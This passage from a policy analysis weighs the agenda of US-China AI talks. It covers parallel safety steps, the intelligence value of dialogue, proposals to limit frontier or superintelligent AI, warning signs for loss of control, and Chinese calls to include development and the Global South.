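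MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two countries take "parallel" steps instead of bargaining, an idea they adopt from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each country shares what it has learned about a risk and then decides for itself what to do, without waiting for the other to act. An American laboratory that learns a better way to secure its sandboxes benefits even if no Chinese laboratory copies it. This approach protects the United States from a broken promise but limits what the talks can achieve, because neither country would accept a burdensome restriction unless the other did too.

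Former American officials justify talks more in terms of competition with China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that dialogue helps Washington learn where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to be cut off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

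This argument is persuasive about testing. American officials who know which tests Chinese laboratories run can better judge whether a powerful new Chinese model is safe. But using the talks to look for weaknesses could defeat its own purpose, because Chinese experts who believe the Americans have come for that will prepare careful statements and say little about their failures. Chinese officials can learn from the talks too, and the country with the more advanced models has more to reveal.

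CNAS adds that diplomats can use talks to warn as well as reassure, and that Washington looks responsible if Beijing walks out. The senators' views don't follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach because he thought the two leading countries needed to discuss the limits of the technology.

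The best argument for the talks is probably that Beijing has so far gained little from them at American expense, since neither government has published any commitment to restrict its models or chips. That argument would weaken if Washington began giving up useful policies to keep the talks going.

### Whether the agenda should limit more powerful AI

Other critics think the three subjects are too modest. Employees of leading American laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have called for "pacing the frontier", or controlling how fast companies build more capable systems. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people at essentially all intellectual tasks.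 The title of the Trump administration's dialogue includes almost the same word, but there is apparently no plan to discuss limits on building such systems.

The critics argue that the race causes many of the dangers on the list. A company that fears losing its lead has less time to study why a model behaves strangely. Each government also has a reason to tolerate this, because slowing down alone would help its rival. A warning channel would let the governments report the resulting accidents but would not make anyone slow down.

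Sullivan's article gives several reasons why an agreement on limits would be difficult. The same model can speed up medical research and help design a weapon, so a limit on dangerous systems would also hold back some of that research. In the United States, competing private companies build the models, so the government would have to bring those companies into any agreement. Experts also disagree on how fast AI will improve, which makes it hard to decide how strict a limit should be.

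Negotiators could make a limit easier to check by applying it to the computing power used in training, since large data centers are hard to hide. But the limit would weaken as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves each year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one trained with eight times that much computing power today. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each reduction.

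These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but the subject is still suitable for discussion. McGuire, who wants to preserve the American lead, has proposed safety agreements that would place some constraints on China and "modest constraints" on the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines should wait until the two sides have built up some trust. They also thought Triolo's proposed crisis management mechanism was too ambitious, but about ten weeks later the two governments agreed in principle on an incident channel. Triolo's version was much broader, but the speed of that agreement suggests that expectations can also be too low.

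Discussing loss of control could be a middle course. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe how they visited Shanghai and Beijing in April and urged Chinese officials and researchers to treat loss of control as a shared problem. Kelly presented a method adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts choose warning signs in advance and watch for them. The two countries could agree on such signs without agreeing to slow down. They could also discuss what each would do if the signs appeared, which would come closer to what the critics want.

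### Development and the Global South

Chinese scholars have a different complaint about a narrow agenda. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to leaving AI governance to a small group of advanced countries and wants the Global South to have a role. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants the two countries to discuss employment and to use AI for public health and the climate. For a country with few hospitals, talks limited to hackers and weapons leave out most of what its government hopes to gain from AI.

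Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators think the Trump administration sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent says China is interested because the United States is ahead. Each explanation makes the side offering it look stronger, and neither is good evidence of the other government's motives.

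The United States replies that a dialogue between two countries should not grow into a system for governing everyone. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Other countries also have their own forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a UN meeting in Geneva for all 193 member states and separate gatherings led by the G7 and China. Adding development to the Bessent–He talks would duplicate some of that work and leave less time for incidents that only the two governments can explain to each other.

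The two countries' choices also affect people in countries outside the talks. If Washington and Beijing agreed to delay the release of powerful open models, a hospital in Kenya might wait longer for a free tool, but it would also have more time to install security fixes before criminals got the same model. A small group can negotiate such a rule more quickly, but it should at least consult the countries that the rule would disadvantage.

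The September agreement leaves some room for this, because the dialogue will cover the "risks and benefits" of AI. China could cite "benefits" to propose joint work on medicine or agriculture, and Washington could accept a small project without accepting global regulation. Such a project would do little to stop a cyberattack, but it might give Beijing a reason to keep attending when the discussion turns to Chinese models.
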